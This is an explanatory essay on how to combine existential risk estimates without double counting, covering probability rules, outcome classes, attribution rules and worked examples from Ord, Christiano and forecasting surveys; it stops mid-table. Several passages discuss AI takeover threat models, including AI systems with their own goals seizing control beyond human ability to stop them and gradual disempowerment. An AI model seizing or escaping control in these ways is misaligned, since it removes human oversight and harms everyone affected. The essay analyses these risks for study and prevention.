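# Combining existential risks that exclude, cause or overlap with one another

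## What a total existential risk estimate adds up

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, through human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, or a dystopia that nobody can ever undo. Total existential risk is the probability that at least one such catastrophe, from any source, happens in a stated period. Most estimates cover one source at a time, such as artificial intelligence, pandemics or nuclear war. Adding these estimates together gives the correct total only when no two of the catastrophes can both happen.

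Public health has the same difficulty. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published an assessment of 17 threats to health, including obesity, smoking, high blood pressure and nuclear conflict. It modelled how much of the death and disability from each the world could avoid by 2100. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, warns against adding the results together, because the commission calculated each burden separately and a sum would count overlapping health problems more than once. For example, if a smoker with obesity and high blood pressure died, a sum could count that one death three times.

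### Existential catastrophe

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that counting only extinction, though simpler, makes the definition both too wide and too narrow. It is too wide because humanity must die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, and only premature extinction is a catastrophe anyone could act on. It is too narrow because it leaves out other outcomes that would be about as bad on many views. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level permanently, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Some people who doubt that extinction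 would be so terrible would still count the permanent regime as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition therefore includes both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of potential. Ord's mentions only the destruction of potential, on the ground that extinction destroys it anyway. Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent.

The word "permanently" excludes catastrophes from which humanity recovers. According to the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse of civilisation qualifies only if it is both global and irreversible. A worldwide collapse followed by recovery is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, however many people it kills. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with a chance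 of around 1% that somebody overthrows it, and argues that this small chance should not disqualify it. If that is right, permanence is a matter of degree, and an estimator has to decide how small the chance of recovery must be. Two people who set different thresholds will report different risks of dystopia even if they agree on every fact about the world.

### Sources, pathways and outcomes

Lists of risks are confusing partly because the word "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. A list that includes both "AI risk" and "extinction risk" therefore mixes a cause with an event.

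A source is what people attribute a risk to, a pathway is a causal sequence that starts from a source, and an outcome is the final state the pathway leads to. For example, war is a source, a war that leads to a dictatorship is a pathway, and permanent dictatorship is an outcome. The same source can start other pathways, since a nuclear war might instead end in famine and extinction, and the same outcome can have other sources, such as a coup that relies on AI surveillance without a war. A list such as "AI, war, dictatorship" mixes sources with an outcome, and a single future in which AI helps to start a war that ends in dictatorship could appear in it three times.

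It is harder to attribute a catastrophe to one risk when its causes build up slowly. Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive pathways, in which a very advanced AI system causes one abrupt disaster, with accumulative ones, in which smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. If that shock is a war, it is unclear whether to count the collapse under war or AI.

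Forecasters disagree about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. It asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the people alive within five years, a far lower bar than an existential catastrophe. Supposing that AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% probability to an AI-related catastrophe of this kind by 2100, and 15% to one from any cause. Respondents who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every pathway to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI pathways as substantial risks in their own right. At least part of this disagreement seems to be about which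 catastrophes count as AI-related, so two people could disagree even if they expected exactly the same future.

### One figure for everything

In 2020 Ord put total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explains that this is his best guess at the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, allowing for the efforts he expects people to make. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring the dangers, his guess would be about one in three. Anyone who compares one in six with somebody else's total needs to know whether that total allows for expected efforts or assumes that humanity mostly ignores the dangers.

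Ord also dates a catastrophe in an unusual way, to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come well before anybody dies. For an asteroid, that is the last moment when deflecting it or stockpiling food could still have worked. Climate change might pass the point of no return this century and lead to collapse in a later one, and Ord's estimate would include that catastrophe.

The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that a single figure lets people compare particular risks by how much each contributes to the total, assuming that all existential catastrophes are roughly equally bad. The total also helps people estimate how long humanity could survive a dangerous period. Ord thinks that humanity could survive only a handful of centuries at the present level of risk. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving four centuries would be about 48%.

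A total existential risk estimate covers every cause, whereas "P(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of doom, usually refers to AI alone. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Harford also cites the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which a group of AI models makes new forecasts every week. The models gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, where a catastrophe means on the order of a billion deaths. Any future in which AI kills everyone by 2036 is also one in which a billion people die by 2050, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. It is lower, so nobody could consistently hold both estimates. This disagreement is easy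 to miss when the estimates are read separately, because they cover different causes, outcomes and periods.

### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

Combining estimates requires a few terms from probability theory, which the example of war and dictatorship can illustrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a great war has a 20% chance of happening this century. The chance of a permanent dictatorship is 30% if the war happens and 5% if it does not.

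The 30% is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Its notation is P(B | A), which people read as "the probability of B given A". The probability that both events happen is their joint probability. It equals the probability of the first multiplied by the conditional probability of the second:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Here the product is 20% × 30%, or 6%. Ord calculates the AI part of his one-in-six estimate the same way, by multiplying a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

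The marginal probability of dictatorship is its probability averaged over everything else that might happen, including war. Pathways through war contribute 6% and pathways without war contribute 80% × 5%, or 4%, so the marginal probability is 10%. An estimator asked for "the risk of permanent dictatorship" should give this number. Someone who pictures only a peaceful century will answer 5% by mistake, which is half the true figure.

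Two events are mutually exclusive if they cannot both happen, so their joint probability is zero. They are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, so their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. The two ideas are close to opposites, because when two possible events are mutually exclusive, learning that one happened reduces the probability of the other to zero. In ordinary speech, "separate" might describe either kind of event.

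### The rule for two events

The probability that at least one of two events happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding the first two terms counts twice every future in which both events happen, so the formula subtracts those futures once. If A happens in 10 of 100 equally likely futures and B also happens in 10, the number of futures with at least one of the two events depends only on how many futures include both.

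| How A and B relate | Probability of B given A | Probability of both | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Neither occurs without the other | 100% | 10% | 10% |

If A and B each have a 10% probability, and B has a 50% chance of happening if A does, the probability of both is 5% and the total is 15%. If we know only the two 10% probabilities, the total could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. Narrowing that range requires a judgement about how the events are related.

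The rule also applies to subtraction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts' median answers were 10% for an AI-related catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. For someone who held both views, the probability of a non-AI catastrophe would be 5% if the two kinds of catastrophe excluded each other. If both could happen before 2100, it could be anything from 5% to 15%.

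In the table, the total falls as the two risks become more strongly correlated, because the table keeps both marginal probabilities at 10%. This doesn't mean that a world in which one disaster causes another is safer. Someone who learns that war makes dictatorship more likely may find that their original estimate for dictatorship ignored war, and will then have to raise it. That increase can easily outweigh the reduction in the total from overlap.

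### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities that go into a total are judgements. No existential catastrophe has ever happened to humanity, so nobody can estimate these probabilities by counting past cases, the way they could with rolls of a die.

Natural risks come closest to being an exception. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and Ord points out to Wiblin and colleagues that a species facing a 1% risk of extinction in each of them would almost certainly have died out by now. Its chance of lasting this long would be about two in a billion. The natural risk per century must therefore be much lower than 1%, unless it has been rising. But we can't use this record to estimate the risk from engineered pathogens or advanced AI, which did not exist for nearly all of it. Even where the data on natural risks are good, estimates still require judgement. Astronomers can say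 that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth in about one century in 1.5 million, but nobody has data on whether humanity would survive the impact.

Ord warns readers of *The Precipice* not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective, since they are meant to show the right order of magnitude (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). Others doubt that even this is possible. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who called a 10% P(doom) "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The usual discipline for forecasters, which Harford credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. A forecast that everyone will die can't be confirmed this way, because nobody would be left to check it.

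Because these estimates are judgements, they can change even when the world does not. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given almost four years after the book came out, Ord lowers his estimate of the risk from climate change for two reasons. Humanity's efforts have reduced the danger by putting emissions on a lower path than they would otherwise have taken. Climate scientists have also narrowed their estimates of how strongly the planet warms in response to carbon, which means the danger was always smaller than people had feared. Ord also raises his estimate of the risk from nuclear war, mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race.

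These inputs are too rough for a difference between 19% and 20% to be meaningful, but it is worth some effort to distinguish 10% from 20% and to find any catastrophe that has been counted twice or left out.

### The order of the work

An estimator first defines the outcomes so that each catastrophe counts once, because no formula can correct for accidental overlap between them. The estimator then judges whether one pathway in each important pair rules out the other, causes it, or only tends to accompany it. The probabilities can be safely combined only after these steps. Timing complicates the result, since extinction in 2050 would prevent a dictatorship in 2080. Steps or causes shared by several pathways also complicate it, and usually require an explicit causal model.

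Epistemic collapse and authoritarian lock-in are hard for such a model to handle because each can make the other more likely. Epistemic collapse is a society's loss of the ability to establish shared facts and correct its errors. Authoritarian lock-in is rule by a person or small group that has become practically impossible to remove. Once the model's structure is in place, the remaining steps are to collect people's estimates, check whether those for the individual risks are consistent with the total, and use the total to decide which risks to reduce.

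## Define the outcomes so that each catastrophe is counted once

Most double counting starts when somebody lists the risks, before anyone estimates a probability. Suppose a group uses AI to design a deadly virus, releases it, seizes power in the panic and sets up a permanent dictatorship. On a list with the headings "AI", "biology" and "dictatorship", this future belongs under all three. Overlaps like this are plausible. ALLFED's *systemic cascading and compound risks*, a page from a non-profit that plans how to feed people after global disasters, warns that AI may lower the barriers to engineering bioweapons and so worsen the threat of pandemics.

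Four futures with invented probabilities show how large the error can be. At most one of them can happen.

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| A virus engineered without AI kills everyone | 2% |
| An AI system permanently takes control from humans | 4% |
| A group uses an AI-designed virus to seize power permanently | 3% |
| A group seizes power permanently in an ordinary coup | 1% |

The total risk is 10%. A list sorted by outcome gives this total, with 2% for extinction, 4% for permanent rule by AI and 4% for permanent human dictatorship. A list sorted by source also gives 10%, as long as the estimator assigns the coup using the AI-designed virus to only one source. But the mixed list gives 7% for AI, 5% for biology and 4% for dictatorship, a total of 16%, because it counts that coup three times. If three specialists supplied the three figures, none of them would know that the other two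 had included the same coup.

### Christiano's estimates of 2023

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a set of estimates that overlap in several places. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* restates them with diagrams. Christiano gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover, made up of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the creation of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity irreversibly damaging its future in the same period.

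The probability of takeover or mass death is 22% + 20% − 11%, or 31%. Adding only the first two figures would give 42%, which counts mass death caused by an AI takeover twice, because its 11 points are included in both figures. The other 9 points for mass death cover other causes, such as a more destructive war, that result from building AI or occur during the rapid change that follows.

The 46% is not a further risk to add to these two. It is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Anyone who added the three headline figures would get 88%, almost twice Christiano's total. Dividing the estimates into futures that exclude each other removes the problem:

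| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover that kills most humans within ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover that does not | 11% |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The first 11% entry in the table leaves out deaths after ten years, so the two 11% entries don't show that half of all takeovers kill most people. "Most humans" means more than half, and humanity might recover from a war that killed 60% of people. Christiano still put all 9 percentage points for mass death without takeover into the irreversible total, and later acknowledged that he had been imprecise in treating such deaths as about as likely as extinction.

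Calling the whole 46% "AI risk" can also cause double counting. Christiano said he would not describe a death as "from AI" if AI sped up the world and something else then killed everyone. A reader who added a separate estimate for nuclear war to the 46% would count some of the same wars twice. Christiano also asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, but a mistake that turns 46% into 88% matters even at that precision.

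### A later statement about a different quantity

In November 2026, Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks about AI in Toronto, that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but he would count a takeover as terrible even if they survived.

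Christiano's 22% and the coin flip can't be compared directly, so they don't show that his estimate of a takeover rose to 50% in three years. The 22% had no fixed deadline and allowed for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a takeover. The coin flip covers only three years and assumes that development continues at full speed. It is closer to another figure Christiano gave in 2023, a probability of about 50% that AI built by humans would take over if nobody tried to prevent it. Those two still differ, because developers could move fast and still take some precautions.

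A takeover within three years is also a takeover at some point, so the three-year probability can't be higher than the probability with no deadline. If Christiano now puts the three-year risk above 22% after allowing for a possible slowdown, his estimate with no deadline must have risen too. He told the Toronto audience it was hard to say exactly what "high" meant.

A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave a figure for a shorter period, saying that the risk of a takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more exact than the remark, since Christiano was only saying which of two very different numbers was closer. Christiano also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans,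 within a year. Dividing the 10% by this one third does not give a valid estimate (about 30%) of how often superintelligence leads to a takeover, because only the one third is conditional on developers not slowing down. Christiano thinks the one-year risk is significantly more than 10% if developers proceed at full speed and without serious precautions.

### Unclear labels and wide remainders

Christiano explained how his categories overlap, so readers can correct for it. It is harder to check the estimates that Ord published in 2020. Ord gives "unaligned artificial intelligence" a chance of about 1 in 10 of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and gives no other estimate for AI. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the researcher Michael Aird finds five kinds of danger that the label might include:

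- AI systems that do not even try to follow their operators' instructions or values
- systems that try to follow them but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator
- systems that serve the values people believe they have, when their real values are different
- systems without goals of their own that destabilise the world as a side effect, for example by upsetting nuclear strategy

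Ord mostly discusses AI that seizes control for itself, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to AI. Aird can't tell whether the 1 in 10 covers all five dangers. It might cover only some of them, either because Ord considers the rest negligible or because he never estimated them. If Ord left out substantial dangers, his total is too low. Aird tentatively thinks at least the first four on the list contribute substantially.

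The same label also makes it impossible to check for double counting. Ord gives "other" risks from human activity a chance of about 1 in 50. This category covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. A dictator who uses obedient AI to rule permanently could belong under "unaligned AI" or under "other". Ord may well have kept the categories apart, but readers can't tell whether his table includes this future once, twice or not at all.

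These catch-all categories are too large to ignore. Ord gives "unforeseen" risks from human activity about 1 in 30 and the five "other" risks a total of 1 in 50, compared with about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Aird infers that Ord must consider at least some of the five much greater than nuclear war. Even if all five were equal, each would be about four times as great. But Ord does not say how he divides the 1 in 50 among them, so someone who wants to replace his estimate of the risk of dystopia with their own cannot know how much to subtract.

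### Fix the period and the threshold of permanence

An estimator can avoid most of these problems by settling a few definitions before assigning probabilities. One is the period the estimate covers. If powerful AI arrives in 2095, "within ten years of powerful AI" runs until 2105, so it overlaps with "by 2100" but neither period contains the other. The estimator also needs a rule for dating a catastrophe. If a dictatorship begins in 2090 and becomes impossible to remove in 2110, whether it falls before a 2100 deadline depends on whether the rule uses the date it began or the date it became permanent. Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which here would be 2110 unless the dictatorship's permanence was already unavoidable in 2090.

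The threshold for permanence should be the same for every outcome. If a collapse counted as permanent even with a 10% chance of recovery, but a dictatorship only with a 1% chance, collapse would look like the larger problem partly because its definition was looser.

Permanence also depends on how far ahead the estimator looks. Bostrom points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that a stagnant civilisation is more likely over a longer period to either escape its stagnation or decline further, perhaps to extinction. A regime that would probably survive for a thousand years might have little chance of surviving for a million.

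### Choose one sorting principle

Aird's *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms* distinguishes between sorting risks by source, by outcome and by pathway. Any of the three can produce a correct total if the whole list uses it.

Pathways alone can be sorted in several ways. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* classifies each extinction risk by how it starts, how it becomes global and how it reaches everyone. For example, if terrorists release an engineered virus that eventually kills everyone, the risk is "malicious" by how it starts, "cascading" by how it becomes global and "vector" by how it reaches everyone. Adding the probability of malicious risks to that of cascading risks would count this virus twice.

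Total existential risk is usually easiest to calculate by sorting catastrophes by outcome, because a future can have many causes but only one final state. Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes according to whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

| Class | Does humanity reach maturity? | What happens |
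|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Humanity dies out first |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Humanity survives, but it never recovers from a collapse, stops progressing, or collapses again and again |
| Flawed realisation | Yes | Humanity achieves only a small part of what it could have, or starts well in a way that is bound to fail |
| Subsequent ruination | Yes | Humanity's prospects are good until later events ruin them |

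Permanent dictatorship can fall under either of two existing classes. A world government that blocks new technology would cause permanent stagnation, while one that develops mature technology and puts it to terrible use would be a flawed realisation. Adding "dictatorship" as a fifth class would count both futures twice.

Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but the other two classes also depend on a value judgement. Bostrom imagines a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, where arguably nobody benefits from the wealth. Two people could agree on every fact about that future and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Read literally, this means that if AI killed every human and then built an advanced civilisation, the result would not be "human extinction", although it might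 well be a flawed realisation. Ord would call it a world without humans. Someone who combined one forecaster's extinction estimate with another's dystopia estimate could count this future twice, or miss it, without noticing that the forecasters defined extinction differently.

### Decide how to attribute catastrophes with several causes

Sorting by outcome does not show how much of the total risk comes from AI, which many people want to know. Attribution is simple when one event causes the whole catastrophe. But *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* notes that a catastrophe can also come from several events at once or from a chain of events, and then the estimator needs a rule for attributing it. In the four invented futures at the start of this section, the choice of rule affects only the 3% assigned to the AI-designed virus, because the other futures each have a single source.

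| Rule | AI | Biology | Politics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 7% | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Last cause | 4% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Necessary cause | 7% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Shared credit | 5% | 3% | 2% | 10% |

Attributing a catastrophe to its first cause helps identify where it could be prevented. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks by their origin partly because addressing the source is often the most effective way to prevent them. But a chain of events rarely has an obvious beginning. The table treats the use of AI to design the virus as the first cause, yet the group presumably wanted power before it used AI, which would make politics the first cause instead. This rule also gives no weight to later failures, such as a slow response to the outbreak.

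Attributing a catastrophe to its last cause has the opposite fault, because it ignores whatever left the world so vulnerable. In the slow collapses that Kasirzadeh describes, this rule would put all the blame on a modest final shock and ignore the decades of damage before it. It might also assign almost no blame to nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the main threats, finds it unclear whether nuclear war or pandemics could plausibly cause extinction, but argues that a civilisation that avoids these disasters will be better able to deal with threats that could. If a nuclear war left the survivors too weak to stop an engineered virus, the last-cause rule would attribute their extinction entirely to the virus.

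The necessary-cause rule assigns a catastrophe to every source without which it would not have happened. Its figures estimate how much the total would fall if a source disappeared. In the example, removing AI would lower the total by 7 of its 10 points, unless the group turned to an ordinary coup instead. The figures are not shares of the total, so they can add up to more than it, as they do here (16%), or to less. If a nuclear war and an asteroid impact happened in the same year and either would have been enough to end civilisation, neither was necessary, so the rule would assign the catastrophe to no source.

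Sharing the credit keeps the sum correct. In the table, AI, biology and politics each get one of the 3 points for the AI-designed virus. But equal shares depend on how finely the estimator divides the causes. If "politics" became two causes, weak courts and ambitious generals, AI's share would fall from a third to a quarter with no change in the future itself. The shares also understate the benefit of removing a source. AI gets 5 points here, but removing it could prevent 7.

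An estimator whose breakdown has to add up to the total can reasonably assign each catastrophe to its first cause, assign it to its last cause, or divide it among its causes, as long as readers know which method was used. Necessary-cause figures are more useful for deciding what to prevent, but they belong in a separate table with a warning not to add them together.

### Add a remainder category

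No list will include every catastrophe, so every list needs a category for the rest. The safest way to define this category is as any existential catastrophe that does not belong in another category on the list. Christiano's 15% estimate works this way, because it covers damage to the future that involves neither a takeover nor the death of most humans. If the category is defined by examples, such as "dystopias and other technologies", it can easily overlap with the named categories.

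It also helps to keep the remainder small by giving a separate line to each known risk the estimator has an opinion about. Ord's distinction between "other" and "unforeseen" risks is useful here because an estimator can list only the "other" risks individually. When somebody later identifies an unforeseen risk, its probability should usually come out of the remainder. The total should rise only if the discovery shows that the original remainder was too small.

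Humanity's long survival provides a check on the remainder for natural risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use it to limit the combined risk from all natural processes, including unknown ones. They conclude that the annual probability of extinction from these processes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or roughly 0.7% and 0.1% per century. A 2% estimate for extinction from "other natural risks" this century would therefore be too high.

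### Test the definitions with awkward cases

The last step before estimating is to describe some futures that are hard to classify and ask two people to sort them separately. Each future should go into exactly one category, and both people should choose the same one. If they disagree, the definitions need another rule.

Suppose civilisation collapses and recovers repeatedly for a million years, and humanity then dies out without ever reaching technological maturity. This fits the wording of Bostrom's definition of human extinction, but he classifies repeated collapses as permanent stagnation, while noting that they would eventually end in extinction. Catastrophes that follow one another often need a rule for choosing between classes. A suitable rule is to use the class that applied when humanity lost its potential, which here is stagnation.

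A civilisation that flourishes for a thousand years and then destroys itself in a war is also hard to classify. It counts as a flawed realisation if the war was bound to happen from the start, and as subsequent ruination otherwise. Even someone who had watched the whole history might be unable to tell which. An estimator who needs only the total risk can merge the two classes.

It is harder to decide whether to count an AI takeover that leaves people alive and comfortable, and the decision affects the total. Christiano wrote in 2023 that a takeover might not even be an objectively terrible future. In Toronto he called it "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". If losing control is enough to destroy humanity's potential, all 22 percentage points of his 2023 takeover estimate belong in the total. If what the AI does with its control also matters, some of the 11 points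 for takeovers that do not kill most humans within ten years may have to be left out.

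## Decide whether two pathways exclude, cause or accompany each other

After defining the outcomes, the estimator takes the pathways two at a time and asks whether learning that one had happened would change the probability of the other. For pathways A and B, the estimator compares P(B | A) with P(B | not A), the probability of B if A does not happen. If the two are equal, the pathways are independent. A supervolcano eruption and the arrival of a large asteroid are close to independent, since neither affects the other. A and B tend to exclude each other if P(B | A) is lower than P(B | not A), and to occur together if it is higher.

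The estimator then has to explain any difference. A may affect B, B may affect A, or some third condition may affect both. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because learning that A happened changes the probability of B by the same factor as learning that B happened changes the probability of A. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a great war triples the probability of a permanent dictatorship, from an average of 10% to 30%. Learning that a dictatorship had arisen would also triple the probability that there had been a war, from 20% to 60%.

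### Pathways that cannot both happen

Some outcomes exclude each other by definition. Human extinction and a human dictatorship can't exist at the same time, because a dictatorship needs living people. But a dictatorship might rule for two centuries and then start a war that killed everyone. If the dictatorship had destroyed humanity's potential before the war, this future belongs under dictatorship alone.

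Other pathways exclude each other because each would put a different party in a position that only one can hold. If an AI system controls the world, no human group does, so an estimator can normally add the probabilities of AI takeover and human takeover. This exclusion is less certain than one that follows from a definition, because one takeover could follow the other. For example, a general might use AI to seize power and later lose it to the same AI. The estimator would then need a rule for deciding which takeover to count.

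A takeover by AI and a takeover by a small group using AI exclude each other, but both become more likely if superhuman AI arrives. Suppose it does, and AI takes over in 20% of futures. In 10% of the remaining futures, a small group uses AI to take over. The probability of human takeover is then 10% × 80%, or 8%, and the probability of either takeover is 28%. If researchers found a way to make AI perfectly obedient, the probability of AI takeover would fall to zero, but the probability of human takeover would rise to 10%, because the group would have its chance in every future. It might rise further, since an obedient AI would be a better tool for a dictator.

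Most people could also lose control without an AI takeover or a human takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government, so voting and consumer choice lose their influence. An estimator who listed only the two takeovers would miss this future.

How much each kind of takeover should count towards the total risk depends on what the new ruler would do with its power. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that an AI or person who seized power is unlikely to be typical. The AI would probably be one whose safety training had failed. The person would be more likely than most to be ruthless or self-obsessed, and might be sadistic or vengeful.

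Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, partly because developers reward AI systems for kindness, while evolution often favoured selfishness in humans. But Davidson expects future systems to get much more of their training from automated tasks that reward success, which weakens the argument. An estimator who accepted the argument might count a larger share of human takeovers than of AI takeovers as existential catastrophes.

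### Find out what causes a correlation

When two pathways tend to occur together, one may cause the other. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, give the example of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which spread in the wake of the First World War. Or they may have a common cause. Hostility between great powers could lead to both a reckless AI race and a bioweapons programme, even if neither affected the other.

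A common cause can produce the same probabilities as direct causation. For example, the great powers might become bitter rivals in 100 of 300 equally likely futures. War breaks out in 60 of those 100 and a permanent dictatorship arises in 30, including 18 that have both. Neither happens in the other 200 futures. War therefore has a probability of 20%, and the probability of dictatorship is 30% if there is a war (18 of 60) and 5% if there is not (12 of 240). These figures are the same as in the earlier example, but here war has no effect on dictatorship.

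Without intervention, the probability of dictatorship is 10% and that of war is 20%. The table shows what prevention would achieve under three explanations of these figures.

| Explanation | Dictatorship, if somebody prevents war | War, if somebody prevents dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| War causes dictatorship | 5% | 20% |
| Dictatorship causes war | 10% | 16% |
| Rivalry causes both | 10% | 20% |

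The probability of at least one of the two events is 24% under all three explanations, but anyone trying to prevent dictatorship needs to know which explanation is right. Preventing war would halve the risk of dictatorship under the first explanation and leave it unchanged under the other two. If rivalry is the cause, only reducing the rivalry would help.

An estimator can choose between the explanations by imagining that luck alone prevents the war. For example, an officer might recognise a false missile warning just in time, with everything else about the world unchanged. If dictatorship then seems less likely, the estimator believes that war would help to cause it. If it seems just as likely, the estimator probably had the surrounding hostility in mind.

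It also helps to write out the steps in each pathway. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk, argues that saying bioengineering could lead to extinction is not enough. In a typical pathway, researchers create a dangerous pathogen, the knowledge spreads, somebody uses it, and the resulting pandemic causes a collapse that humanity never recovers from. Other pathways skip some of these steps. If the pathogen escapes from the laboratory by accident, restrictions on publishing the research will not help, but better laboratory safety might. The group's diagrams are not designed to show feedback loops or interactions between risks, so an estimator who uses them has to add those links.

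### Catastrophes that need more than one event

Two independent events can still be far more dangerous together than apart. The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* defines a compound existential risk as one that arises from two or more distinct events. It gives the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and congestion kept them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who proposed the example, say the collision was possible only because of the attack.

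Two independent events can be more dangerous together than separately, and comparing P(B | A) with P(B | not A) does not reveal this. Suppose that a great war has a 20% probability and a severe pandemic has a 10% probability, and that they are independent. Humanity would survive either one alone but would have a 50% chance of dying out if both struck together. The probability of both is 2%, so the risk of extinction is 1%. If one specialist estimated the risk from war alone and another the risk from pandemics alone, both would answer zero. The estimator therefore also has to ask, for each important pair, how likely a catastrophe would be if both events happened.

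In 2019 the writer Ozy Brennan drew attention to "combination existential risks" by noting that extinctions of other animals commonly have several causes. Poaching and habitat loss threaten both rhinos and giraffes, and civil unrest also threatens giraffes. The black-footed ferret is endangered because it has lost habitat and because hunting and plague have left fewer prairie dogs for it to eat.

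Brennan suggests three ways in which threats to humans might combine:

- Several disasters could shrink the population in turn. For example, a nuclear war might kill everyone outside New Zealand, and a pandemic and natural disasters might then leave too few survivors to sustain a population.
- One event could lead to another that causes extinction. Climate change might raise international tensions and so start a world war or an AI race.
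- Two failures could both be necessary. A moderately superhuman AI might order a deadly virus from a laboratory, whose staff might fail to recognise what they were making.

Brennan's comparison with animals shows that a species can be in danger even if no single threat would destroy it. Brennan does not expect the comparison to be exact, since hunting and habitat loss are not serious existential risks for humans. It is weak evidence about how likely this kind of danger is for humans, because billions of people live across the world and, unlike ferrets, they can prepare for a second disaster after the first. The comparison also fits some of Brennan's cases better than others. The ferret's loss of prey resembles a chain of disasters, but nothing in these animal examples resembles an AI race, which depends on how governments respond to their fears. Animal extinctions also can't help anyone estimate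 the risk of permanent dystopia.

### Risk factors and security factors

Climate change is a risk factor in Brennan's second example because it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* attributes both this term and its opposite, "security factor", to Ord. A security factor makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

The researcher Stephen Clare tried to measure one large risk factor in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022). Clare put the probability of a serious, direct war between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, focusing on the United States, China, India and Russia. The most important part of the model covers weapons that nobody has invented yet, and it uses separate estimates for a century with such a war and a century without one.

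| Step | No great-power war | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
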